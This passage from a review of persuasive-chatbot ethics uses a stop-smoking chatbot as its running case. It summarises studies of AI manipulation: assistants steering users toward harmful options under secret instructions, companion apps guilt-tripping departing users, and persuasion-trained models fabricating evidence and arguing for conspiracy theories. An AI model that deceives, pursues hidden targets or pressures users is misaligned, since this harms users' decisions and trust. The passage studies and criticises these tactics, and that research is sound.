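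The rule can also be too lenient. A designer who has never smoked will readily agree to hear the case for quitting, because she has nothing to give up. A keen marathon runner might agree to a chatbot that keeps urging everyone to run, including people with bad knees. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander accept that people may consent to being persuaded of things that others find objectionable, and rely on their other principles to limit the harm.

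They have a better defence in the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to choose a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in it. A designer would then have to approve the persuasion without knowing whether she would be persuading or being persuaded. If she might turn out to be a smoker with little money and a heart condition, she has to consider what such a smoker needs. This is far more demanding than consulting her own taste, but she can still do it without asking anyone else. *And lead us (not) into persuasion…?* instead derives guidelines from discourse ethics, a theory on which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion. In practice, the health service can ask smokers about the chatbot's goal before setting it, and should include some who don't want to quit.

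### A good cause does not license every method

Users' endorsement of a goal doesn't settle how the chatbot may pursue it. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander think it could be wrong to play on exaggerated fears to get someone to eat fruit, even if the motive is kind. In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014) put a harder version of this question to 124 psychology students in Italy. They used trolley problems, in which saving many lives requires an act that kills one person. A stationmaster or a computer system urged a bystander to act, and the students judged whether the persuader's words were morally acceptable.

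Across three scenarios, 57% accepted a plain argument and 55% accepted a lie. Only 37% accepted an argument that added a promise of becoming a hero, and 24% accepted one that added a threat of lifelong guilt. The lives at stake were the same for every method, so the differences in acceptance reflect the methods. Even with half the world's population in danger, only 29% accepted the threat of guilt. Whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no detectable difference.

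These results support checking goals and methods separately, but they are a poor guide to which methods to allow. In one scenario, the bystander was falsely told that the man he was about to push off a bridge would survive. Students may tolerate such a lie in an emergency, but a health service has time to argue honestly.

### Paternalism and users' own goals

Trying to change adults' habits for their own good can be criticised as paternalism (interfering with people's choices to benefit them). Verbeek raises this concern about technology that discourages smoking, which he argues implies that a longer, safer life is worth more than a shorter, more enjoyable one. Liberal democracies normally leave such judgements to individuals. He therefore wants influential technologies to be shaped through democratic procedures, not by their designers alone.

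A health service can reply that arguing is much milder than legislating, because the smoker can disagree and close the chat. A public service also answers to an elected government, which partly meets Verbeek's demand. But neither point shows that the smoker wants the help.

Appealing to goals that users already hold answers the objection better. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) say that an intention to benefit the persuadee must come before any engineering, and suggest persuasive systems that help people fulfil their own goals, such as exercising more. Many visitors to a stop-smoking page already want to quit. For them, the chatbot supports a decision they have made against a craving they would rather not have, so it is hardly paternalistic. The chatbot can ask at the start whether the visitor wants to quit, cut down or just find out more. If she says she enjoys smoking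 and means to continue, it can offer its case once and stop if she declines.

An aim can be unacceptable even when the user shares it. Someone who is dangerously underweight, for example, may want help losing more weight. A chatbot can also create the goal it is supposed to serve, by getting a user to make small admissions until she "decides" to quit smoking, so the service should record her goal before the chatbot starts to argue. A smoker may also want to quit without wanting to buy nicotine gum, so her goal justifies a sponsored recommendation for the gum only to the extent that it would help her quit.

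Addiction often keeps people from doing what they want. But if designers conclude from this that a smoker's refusal doesn't really express what she wants, they could dismiss every objection as a symptom of addiction, and no refusal would ever count.

Verbeek defends influence more subtly, drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault. He argues that freedom lies in how people relate to the influences on them, since nobody escapes influence altogether. He cites a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg of a system that kept cars within the speed limit, in which many drivers came to enjoy the calmer driving it imposed. Their approval is some evidence that the system served them, but people can also get used to things that harm them, and a designer cannot count on approval in advance.

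### Who is responsible

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander compare persuasive technology to a slot machine that entices people to gamble away their savings. The machine's creators and purchasers, not the machine, are responsible for the motives, methods and outcomes built into it, and they share responsibility with the gamblers for the choice to gamble. Each party can still be fully responsible. If Brian talks Fannie into a murder, for example, both are responsible for it. Programmers also cannot excuse themselves by saying they were hired to do the work.

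A language model may produce an appeal to guilt that nobody built in. Its designers are still responsible for guarding against such appeals, because they know that language models sometimes produce them, even though they cannot foresee the exact wording.

Al Anaissy and colleagues extend responsibility to the companies that buy, distribute and promote a chatbot, and note that these companies may change over time. They don't say which company should be responsible for what. It would be sensible to divide the duties by what each party controls. This division is separate from the legal duties the EU places on providers and deployers.

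The developer of the stop-smoking chatbot knows the most about how the system behaves, so it should disclose known faults and warn the health service when an update might change how the chatbot argues. The health service, as deployer, chooses the goal and the audience, decides whether to take the sponsor's money, and can switch the chatbot off. The gum maker is responsible for its claims about the product and for the conditions it attaches to its payment. If its contract requires the chatbot to mention gum in every conversation, the gum maker is responsible for that requirement even though it wrote no code.

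Suppose the chatbot urges nicotine gum on a smoker who has just mentioned a serious heart condition, without suggesting that she ask a doctor first. The developer, the service and the sponsor are each responsible for their own failures, even if the others also failed. The developer is at fault if it knew that the model tends to overlook such details and didn't disclose it. The service is at fault if it never tested for this problem, and the sponsor is at fault if it insisted on the recommendation regardless of the user's health.

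Users have some responsibility too. Berdichevsky and colleagues expect them to consider the predictable results of being persuaded, if they know the technology is persuasive. A smoker who knows the gum maker is paying for the chatbot can discount its advice or ask about alternatives. If nobody has told her about the payment, it is unfair to blame her for trusting the advice.

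## Choosing methods that persuade without manipulating

Even a smoker who wants to quit may object to how a chatbot argues with her. Designers can pick methods from several published lists of persuasion strategies, but these lists describe what tends to work without separating fair methods from unfair ones.

### Lists of strategies

Fogg's book on persuasive technology contains forty principles. Al Anaissy and colleagues pick out the ones that matter most for chatbots, and many of these concern computers in a social role. According to Fogg, software persuades better when it resembles its users, praises them, does them a favour or takes on an authoritative role. He also warns that software loses credibility quickly after a serious error and that this loss may be hard to reverse.

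The psychologist Robert Cialdini has a shorter list of six principles. People return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or chosen (commitment and consistency), copy others (social proof), agree more readily with people they like (liking), defer to authority, and value what is running out (scarcity).

Wang and colleagues took their list from real conversations. They paired up online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. After collecting 1,017 of these dialogues, they labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of them and identified ten strategies. Seven are appeals:

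- logical appeal, which gives reasons and evidence
- emotion appeal, which arouses empathy, anger or guilt, or tells a moving story
- credibility appeal, which cites credentials and objective sources
- foot-in-the-door, which makes a small request before a larger one
- self-modelling, in which the persuader promises to donate too
- personal story, about someone's experience of giving or of receiving help
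- donation information, which explains how to give

The other three are questions about whether the person has heard of the charity, what they think of it, and what relevant experience they have.

A chatbot can't simply copy these sentences. One persuader wrote that they and their brother had replaced birthday gifts with donations, and another offered to match the other person's donation. Both statements would be false from a chatbot, which has no brother or money. The labels are also too broad to show which appeals are fair. "Emotion appeal" covers both sympathy for a child in a war zone and guilt about refusing to help, and "authority" covers both a real clinician's advice and a chatbot posing as a doctor.

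### What makes influence manipulative

A guilt trip is a useful test case because it can be completely open. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks it is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Mike hides nothing, and he may well be telling the truth about his fear. A chatbot could do the same to a smoker who has mentioned her daughter, by repeatedly bringing up how frightened the girl must be.

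On one influential account, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that people usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them, whereas manipulation works because they don't notice or understand it. They describe someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of this person, they are tempting the person but not manipulating them. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, they are manipulating the person, even though this leads to a better decision. In a related article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the three add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

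Influence can be open even if no one explains the psychology behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packs would also have to explain why they work. Susser and colleagues think it would not, because an ordinary smoker can guess that health officials are trying to put her off smoking with information, fear and disgust.

On this account, Mike did not manipulate Janice, because she knew what he was doing. Susser and colleagues conclude that the target of such a guilt trip was either coerced, if she could not resist, or moved by a bad reason. Klenk disagrees, and also objects to the account more generally. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. The hidden-influence account implies that the salesman did not manipulate the buyer, although he did exactly what he does to buyers who fall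 for it. Klenk also worries that governments would respond by teaching the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. Defenders could extend the definition to cover attempts to hide influence, but it would still not cover Mike, who never tried to hide anything.

On Robert Noggle's account, as Susser and colleagues summarise it, a manipulator pushes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on whose ideals count. Noggle uses the influencer's, and Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so he is not manipulating her. Barnhill instead uses ideals that are objectively in the target's interest, which makes Mike a manipulator if the trip doesn't warrant that much guilt.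 Chatbot designers need a standard like Barnhill's, because a chatbot has no sincere opinion about how guilty a smoker ought to feel.

Klenk himself thinks manipulation is careless influence. A person manipulates someone by using a method to make them do, think or feel something, while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons they may have for it. Someone who cares about the target's good can still manipulate them. A parent who tricks a small child into eating vegetables may know that vegetables are healthy, but the trick doesn't show the child why to eat them. Klenk uses "manipulation" as a neutral description, and he suspects that such influence is often permissible with young children. Mike manipulates Janice if he would have used her guilt even if feeling guilty didn't help her see whether she should go, and a whole weekend of repetition suggests that he would have.

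On this account, a team that tests fifty messages and keeps whichever gets the most bookings is influencing people carelessly, even if the winner is a sound argument. The same is true of a designer whose only instruction to a language model is to be as persuasive as possible.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by a system's output, so nobody has to work out what a chatbot intended. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Unlike co-author Susser's earlier definition, this one does not require the influence to be hidden.

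El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, which manipulation does to a person's decision-making, from outcome harm, which follows from the decision. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to a harmful decision. They add that arguments in language the listener can't understand are closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. This would apply to a chatbot that used medical terms a smoker couldn't understand, even if every sentence were true.

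They also sort the ways AI persuades into six mechanisms. Deception and "manipulative strategies", such as fearmongering and social pressure, carry the highest risk of process harm. Human-like traits, building rapport and changing how options appear rank in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest. Guilt appeals count as manipulative strategies, so a reviewer using this scheme would flag Mike's weekend of complaints, but would still have to judge whether the guilt damaged Janice's decision-making. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a claim that they lost autonomy needs empirical evidence. Janice, for example, may have thought it over and decided that one holiday was not worth her parents' distress.

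### Questions for a designer

None of these accounts settles every case, but each suggests a question that the designer of the stop-smoking chatbot can ask about a method:

- **Openness:** would it still work if the smoker understood what the chatbot was doing?
- **Fit:** do the beliefs and emotions it produces suit the facts, in strength as well as in kind?
- **Reasons:** does it show her a reason to act, or help her act on a reason she already has, and did the designers choose it for that?
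- **Freedom:** can she think it over and say no without further pressure?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the designer should change the method or drop it. The question about reasons is looser than Klenk's definition. Helping a smoker plan her first day without cigarettes gives her no new reason to quit, but it is hard to object to if she has asked for help. An open guilt trip passes the question about openness, but it fails the one about fit if the guilt is excessive, and the one about freedom if the chatbot keeps going after she has answered.

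| Strategy | Acceptable use | Manipulative use | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | explain a health benefit in plain words | bury her in figures she can't follow | use |
| True expertise | say which clinicians checked the advice | pose as a doctor, or cite a title in place of a reason | use |
| Fear | state the real risk once, with a way to reduce it | exaggerate the danger, or repeat it until she gives in | use sparingly |
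| Personal story | report a real and fairly typical ex-smoker's experience | invent a story, or present a rare success as normal | use if checked |
| Small request first | suggest one smoke-free morning because it is useful practice | get a small yes so that a later no feels inconsistent | use only if the step is useful in itself |
| Scarcity | mention that a class really has two places left | invent a deadline | avoid unless she needs the fact |
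| Praise | acknowledge a week without cigarettes | flatter her just before making a request | use for real achievements |
| Anticipated regret | ask once how she might feel in a year if nothing changes | tell her she will never forgive herself | use sparingly |

The small request is the hardest to judge from a transcript, because the chatbot might suggest a smoke-free morning in the same words whether the designers meant it as practice or as a way to pressure the smoker into agreeing to more. A reviewer would need to see the instructions given to the model and what happens after the smoker agrees. If the chatbot then says "you've already shown you're committed" and makes a bigger request, the designers probably cared more about getting a pledge than about giving the smoker practice.

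Scarcity can be a reason to book today, but it is rarely a reason to quit smoking. In the sponsored variant, telling the smoker that a discount on nicotine gum ends tonight would rush her into buying before she had considered a patch or a prescription, even if the statement were true. Anticipated regret is more plausibly a reason, because how she will feel later is relevant to what she should do now. The chatbot should ask her how she expects to feel, because otherwise it would be guessing.

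### Emotions that fit the facts

Al Anaissy and colleagues would prefer a chatbot to express no emotion, or the minimum and "only for good cause". They warn that a chatbot can manipulate users by expressing emotions towards them or by appealing to theirs. Their examples include celebration and encouragement as well as fear and impatience. A chatbot that followed this advice literally could not congratulate a smoker on her first week without cigarettes.

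The advice works better when applied to the chatbot's emotions than to the user's. If the chatbot writes "I'm worried about you", it implies that it has feelings and a bond with the user. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have neither, so such remarks always risk deceiving people. "A week is a real achievement" encourages the user without implying either.

Appeals to the smoker's own emotions are different, because some emotions fit the facts. Smoking can kill, and a smoker who feels no fear about that may not have taken it in. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning includes relevant emotional information, and Noggle objects to an emotion only when it doesn't suit the situation. A complete ban on emotional appeals would also be impossible to follow, since accurate figures on lung cancer are frightening however they are worded. Even Al Anaissy and colleagues' sample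 dialogue, in which a chatbot recommends meditation, includes replies that they label as emotional appeals.

A more workable rule is to match the emotion to the size of the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues describe fearmongering as exaggerating small dangers through repetition and treating isolated incidents as trends. The chatbot would do this if it told every smoker about a man who died at thirty as though his case were typical. It could fearmonger even about a serious risk, by bringing up cancer again each time a smoker tried to discuss something else.

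Negative emotions can also do harm that a count of bookings would miss. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The combined personality made no difference to decisions about donating. However, people who talked to pessimistic chatbots tended to give more, even though they were in a lower mood and rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and less competent. The donation result is tentative, but a health service should measure mood and trust as well as bookings, because it needs smokers to come back if their first attempt fails.

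### Hidden aims

A chatbot could still be manipulative after its designer removed every suspect tactic. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people made hypothetical choices about either purchases or emotional problems. Each person considered three situations, such as choosing a weight-loss medication or dealing with criticism at work. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

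All the assistants used GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user's interests. A manipulative one had a secret target, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same target plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option:

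| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secret target | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Secret target and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's choices. With only about 40 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest effect, but the secret target clearly caused most of the harm. However, besides setting the target, the instructions told both manipulative assistants to consider the weaknesses in each user's personality. The assistant with the list relied mostly on pleasant methods such as charm, and used guilt trips in only 2.4% of its replies about purchases and 5.1% of those about emotional problems. A reviewer who searched its transcripts only for threats and guilt would have missed most of its attempts to influence people.

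Users were poor at noticing the assistants' attempts to influence them. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of people who talked to the assistant with only a secret target described it as helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of influence. When the assistant also had the list of tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs. This fits the hidden-influence account, but it doesn't prove that secrecy made the assistants effective, because all of them kept their targets secret. An openly biased assistant might have done nearly as well.

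The choices in the trial were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. Still, the result is directly relevant to the sponsored chatbot. If the chatbot is instructed to steer smokers towards gum whatever their needs, it has a secret target much like the ones in the trial, and forbidding it to use guilt or false deadlines would not remove that target.

### Pressure on users who try to leave

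Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can manipulate users when the company profits from keeping them in a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user on six such apps. It chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, which suggests that companion apps can avoid them.

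The researchers identified six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that the chatbot will suffer
- demanding an answer to a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- acting as if the user needs permission to go

They then tested five of these, all except ignoring the goodbye, on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the plain goodbye did.

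Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to send more messages in reply to all five tactics. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who answered a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Guilt explained none of the effect, even when the chatbot pleaded that it existed only for the user. A guilt trip can therefore keep someone chatting without making them feel guilty, at least after a single chat with an unfamiliar chatbot.

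In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and imagined using the app. They judged all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral reply. Pleading and refusing to let the user go made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but "one more thing", the most effective tactic, had no measurable effect on either. A health service that waited for complaints would therefore probably never hear about that tactic.

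If a stop-smoking chatbot tells a departing user "before you go, there's one thing about your lungs you should know", it is using the same trick as a companion app, even though it has a better reason to keep her talking. The message fails on openness because it holds back a fact to make her curious, and on freedom because she has already said she is leaving. If the fact matters, the chatbot should state it in its goodbye.

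### When a suspect method works better

These limits can make a chatbot less persuasive. In the petition experiment, stepwise commitment beat facts about the issue. An unrestricted mix of strategies did best, but helping people plan came within 2.5 percentage points of it. Planning passes all four questions when a smoker has said that she wants to quit. If the same gap held for stop-smoking bookings, a service that used planning instead of the mix would get 25 fewer bookings for every 1,000 smokers who finished a chat.

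Someone might reply that smoking kills, so 25 bookings justify a little pressure. None of the accounts of manipulation rules this out. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Noggle's view that manipulation is wrong in itself but that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong, and Klenk leaves open whether manipulation is permissible.

For this chatbot, the reply is still weak. Most of the 25 bookings may not lead to anyone quitting, yet the chatbot would pressure all 1,000 smokers, including those who would have booked anyway. Some smokers may trust the service less afterwards. In the sponsored variant, part of the gain would be extra gum sales, which do not justify pressuring the smoker.

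The argument for using a suspect method would be stronger if a trial showed that it helped far more people stay off cigarettes than any fairer method did. Even then, the service could offer the method openly to smokers who wanted it. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people already seek out persuasive techniques in coaching and weight-management services. A smoker who asks the chatbot to nag her every evening, and can stop it at any time, has much less to complain about than one who never asked to be nagged.

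## Keeping the arguments true and complete

A chatbot can avoid every kind of pressure, offer the smoker nothing but reasons, and still mislead her. Even someone who weighs reasons carefully will decide badly if those reasons are false or the most important one is missing. Designers therefore need to check a chatbot's claims as well as its methods. They should look for four faults, shown here with examples from the sponsored variant (the trial in the second row is invented):

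| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "Nicotine gum has no side effects." | compare it with reliable medical information |
| True claim selected to mislead | "In one trial, 17 in 100 gum users had quit after six months," leaving out that 10 in 100 users of a dummy gum had quit too | read what else the source reports |
| Invented source | "A 2024 hospital study found that gum works best for heavy smokers," when no such study exists | look up the study |
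| Overstated confidence | "With this gum, your cravings will be gone in two weeks." | compare the wording with the strength of the evidence |

True statements that mislead by omission are the hardest to catch, because a fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will find nothing false. For example, a chatbot might tell a smoker that nicotine gum gives her a 17% chance of quitting, without mentioning that the gum adds about seven percentage points to the chance she already had. Inventing a source is wrong even if the claim is true, because it makes the claim look better supported than it is.

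### Accuracy when models try harder to persuade

In their 2025 study of political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the factual claims that made their chatbots persuasive were correct. A language model with web search rated 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

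The share of accurate claims was lower when the models were set up to be most persuasive. Instructing them to use facts and evidence reduced it from 78% to 62% in the newer of two GPT-4o releases. In GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive conditions, the chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A user would therefore see six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

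The false claims probably did not make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pressed for more facts runs out of good ones. If so, a health service can insist on accuracy without making its chatbot much less persuasive.

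Training a model on results alone is riskier. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had two small models act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Each had a fixed list of evidence and tried to convince another AI playing a juror. The training rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for changing the juror's belief. Against a sceptical juror, their fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also fabricated more when giving nutrition advice, which was not part of their training.

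When asked, the models could recognise only some of these claims as unsupported, and they got worse at this as training went on. Teaching them to detect fabrications did not reliably solve the problem. Wei and colleagues got better results by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, some clean examples and a penalty for misconduct. The jurors were not human, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have believed the fabrications. Still, a service that trained its chatbot only to increase bookings would reward fabrication in the same way.

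### Arguing people out of false beliefs, and into them

Accurate arguments can have large effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of dialogue. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Both findings held after Costello and colleagues published a correction to the data in September 2026. The corrected main analyses included 2,044 people. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

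In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later tested whether a chatbot could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. With permission to lie, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount, although about nine in ten of the theories were false.

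Users are poor judges of whether a chatbot is telling the truth. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Experience doesn't necessarily help either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Usually, nobody tells a smoker at the end of a chat which claims about gum were wrong.

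A chatbot's makers therefore have to ensure its accuracy, and a simple instruction can help. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without it, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead.

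Some models already behave like this without the instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, even when the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made for the theories were false. An operator that switches model suppliers could therefore lose this safeguard without realizing it.

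The remaining 4.6 points show the limits of a rule against false statements. Costello and colleagues attribute them to paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context or place two truths side by side so they seem connected. For instance, the gum maker's chatbot could say that patches sometimes irritate the skin and then praise the gum, without mentioning that gum can irritate the mouth.

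A chatbot doesn't need to overstate its confidence to persuade. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot conversations 3 to 11 days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The chatbot spent more of its replies on what was still unknown than chatbots had when discussing older conspiracy theories. Belief in conspiracy theories still fell by about seven points compared with an unrelated conversation. Admitting uncertainty did not prevent this drop, though the researchers did not test separately whether it contributed.

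### What public tolerance of lying can justify

In the trolley experiment by Guerini and colleagues, students accepted a lie about as often as an honest argument. Each student judged every scenario and method, for either a human or a machine persuader, and answered yes or no to whether it was morally acceptable to use those words. Acceptance of the lie ranged from 40%, when the bystander had to push a man off a bridge, to 62%, when he only had to divert the trolley. In every scenario, acceptance rates for the lie and the honest argument differed by at most four percentage points.

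Although these averages are similar, some students leaned towards the honest persuader and others towards the liar. When Guerini and colleagues analysed the pattern of answers, they found one factor for general willingness to accept persuasion and a second that separated lies from honest arguments. One possible reason for the split is that the honest persuader asks the bystander to kill someone knowingly, while the liar spares him that knowledge. This reason would not apply to a smoker deciding whether to quit.

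Designers can use surveys of this kind to learn whether a method will offend people and make them trust the service less, but approval in a survey doesn't make it acceptable to lie. The students were judging what someone else could say to a third person, so their approval is not the smoker's consent. Nearly half of them also rejected the lie, even with lives at stake.

### Replacing invented facts with retrieved ones

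A service can also build checks into the software. Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, describe PersuaBot, which tries to keep a language model's persuasive strategies while replacing its unsupported facts. It works as follows:

1. A language model drafts a reply, divides it into sections and labels each with its strategy, such as "tell an impact story".
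2. The software breaks each section into factual claims, searches a collection of documents for evidence, and has the model judge whether the evidence supports each claim.
3. If a section contains an unsupported claim, the model writes a new search query based on the section's purpose. The software uses what it finds to replace the claim, or drops the strategy if it finds nothing.
4. If the user has asked a question, a separate search looks for the answer.
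5. The model rewrites the whole reply using the retrieved facts and the remaining strategies.

In one example, the model raising money for Save the Children invented Maria, a girl who had left school because of poverty and returned with the charity's help. A search for Maria might have found nothing useful. PersuaBot instead searched for an inspiring story about a child the charity had saved, and found Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen.

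Furumai and colleagues had 160 online workers each talk to one of four chatbots. The documents supported 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims, compared with 76.1% for GPT-3.5 without the checks. The workers rated PersuaBot more persuasive, with a score of 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.5, but the experiment did not measure donations.

The method has several weaknesses. "Supported" means only that a document in the collection backs the claim, and here the collection was the charity's own website. If the health service added the gum maker's brochures to its collection, the software would approve any claim in them. PersuaBot also doesn't check opinions or other passages that it classes as non-factual. In the example, it let through a sentence promising that a donation could save more children like Maha and Maya, although that is a claim about what the money will do. The final rewrite comes after the checks,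 so it can introduce new errors.

The most serious weakness is that PersuaBot searches for replacement facts that serve its strategy. A search for inspiring stories will find children the charity helped but not those it failed, so PersuaBot can replace an invented story with a true but unrepresentative one. A stop-smoking chatbot built this way might tell every smoker about a real person who quit easily with gum, and every fact in the story would pass the check.

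### Whether an open advocate owes the other side

Leaving out an argument is not always dishonest. A barrister doesn't present the other side's case, and voters don't expect an election leaflet to list reasons to vote for a rival. A smoker who knows that a chatbot is meant to argue for quitting can discount what it says or ask someone else. If the chatbot volunteered the case for smoking, it might give her an excuse to smoke during withdrawal, and giving both sides equal space would make a weak case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with what people would otherwise hear, since much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading.

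One argument for a duty to disclose counterarguments is that the smoker has only the chatbot to listen to, whereas in court a second barrister answers the first. She can raise the objections she knows about, but she can't ask about a drug interaction or a treatment she has never heard of. A health service also benefits from the trust people place in doctors, so it should not claim a campaigner's freedom to present only one side.

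How much a chatbot should tell a smoker depends on what she already knows. She knows the attractions of smoking well, so the chatbot can argue openly for quitting without making the best case for cigarettes. She knows much less about how to quit, so a chatbot that recommends nicotine gum should tell her, without being asked, if another aid might suit her better.

A chatbot can raise objections and still be persuasive. In Altay's experiment on genetically modified food, a page that listed all the common objections with their answers improved attitudes as much as the chatbot did. But those objections had ready answers. An objection with no good answer may well dissuade some people, and they are the people who most need to hear it.

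### A standard for the stop-smoking chatbot

The health service could adopt these rules for both versions of its chatbot:

1. Every factual claim, including any promise about what will happen to the user, must match a statement that a clinician with no tie to the sponsor has approved.
2. A success rate must come with the rate for people who did not use the treatment, the period it covers and the kind of people studied.
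3. A named source must exist and support the claim as worded. If the sponsor paid for the research, the chatbot must mention that alongside the result.
4. The wording must be no more certain than the evidence. If the chatbot has no approved answer, it must say so and refer the smoker to an adviser.
5. The chatbot must volunteer any fact that could reasonably change the smoker's choice, such as a safety risk, a significant cost or a better alternative.
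6. The service must keep a list of known objections with honest answers, and the chatbot must concede the part of an objection that is true.

The last rule would let the chatbot respond to the worry about weight by saying that many people do gain weight after quitting, that exercise may limit the gain but might not prevent it, and that quitting is still much better for their health. The chatbot could not say that a new sport will keep the weight off.

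## Tailoring arguments and protecting vulnerable users

A chatbot has to fit its arguments to the person. An honest answer about weight gain, for example, is little use to a smoker who is mainly worried that she has already failed to quit four times. Researchers use "tailoring" and "personalisation" for at least three ways of doing this. The chatbot can answer a concern the user has just stated, adjust its words and examples to the user's age or education, or infer something about the user's personality or weaknesses and choose the strategy most likely to work on someone like them.

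Answering a concern the user has stated is the easiest kind of tailoring to defend, because the user raised the subject and can see why the reply follows. Using an inferred weakness is harder to defend, because the user never offered the information and may not know that the chatbot has it. El-Sayed and colleagues give personalisation a low risk ranking, which fits answering a stated concern much better than acting on a guess about what makes someone give in.

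### Evidence on personal profiles

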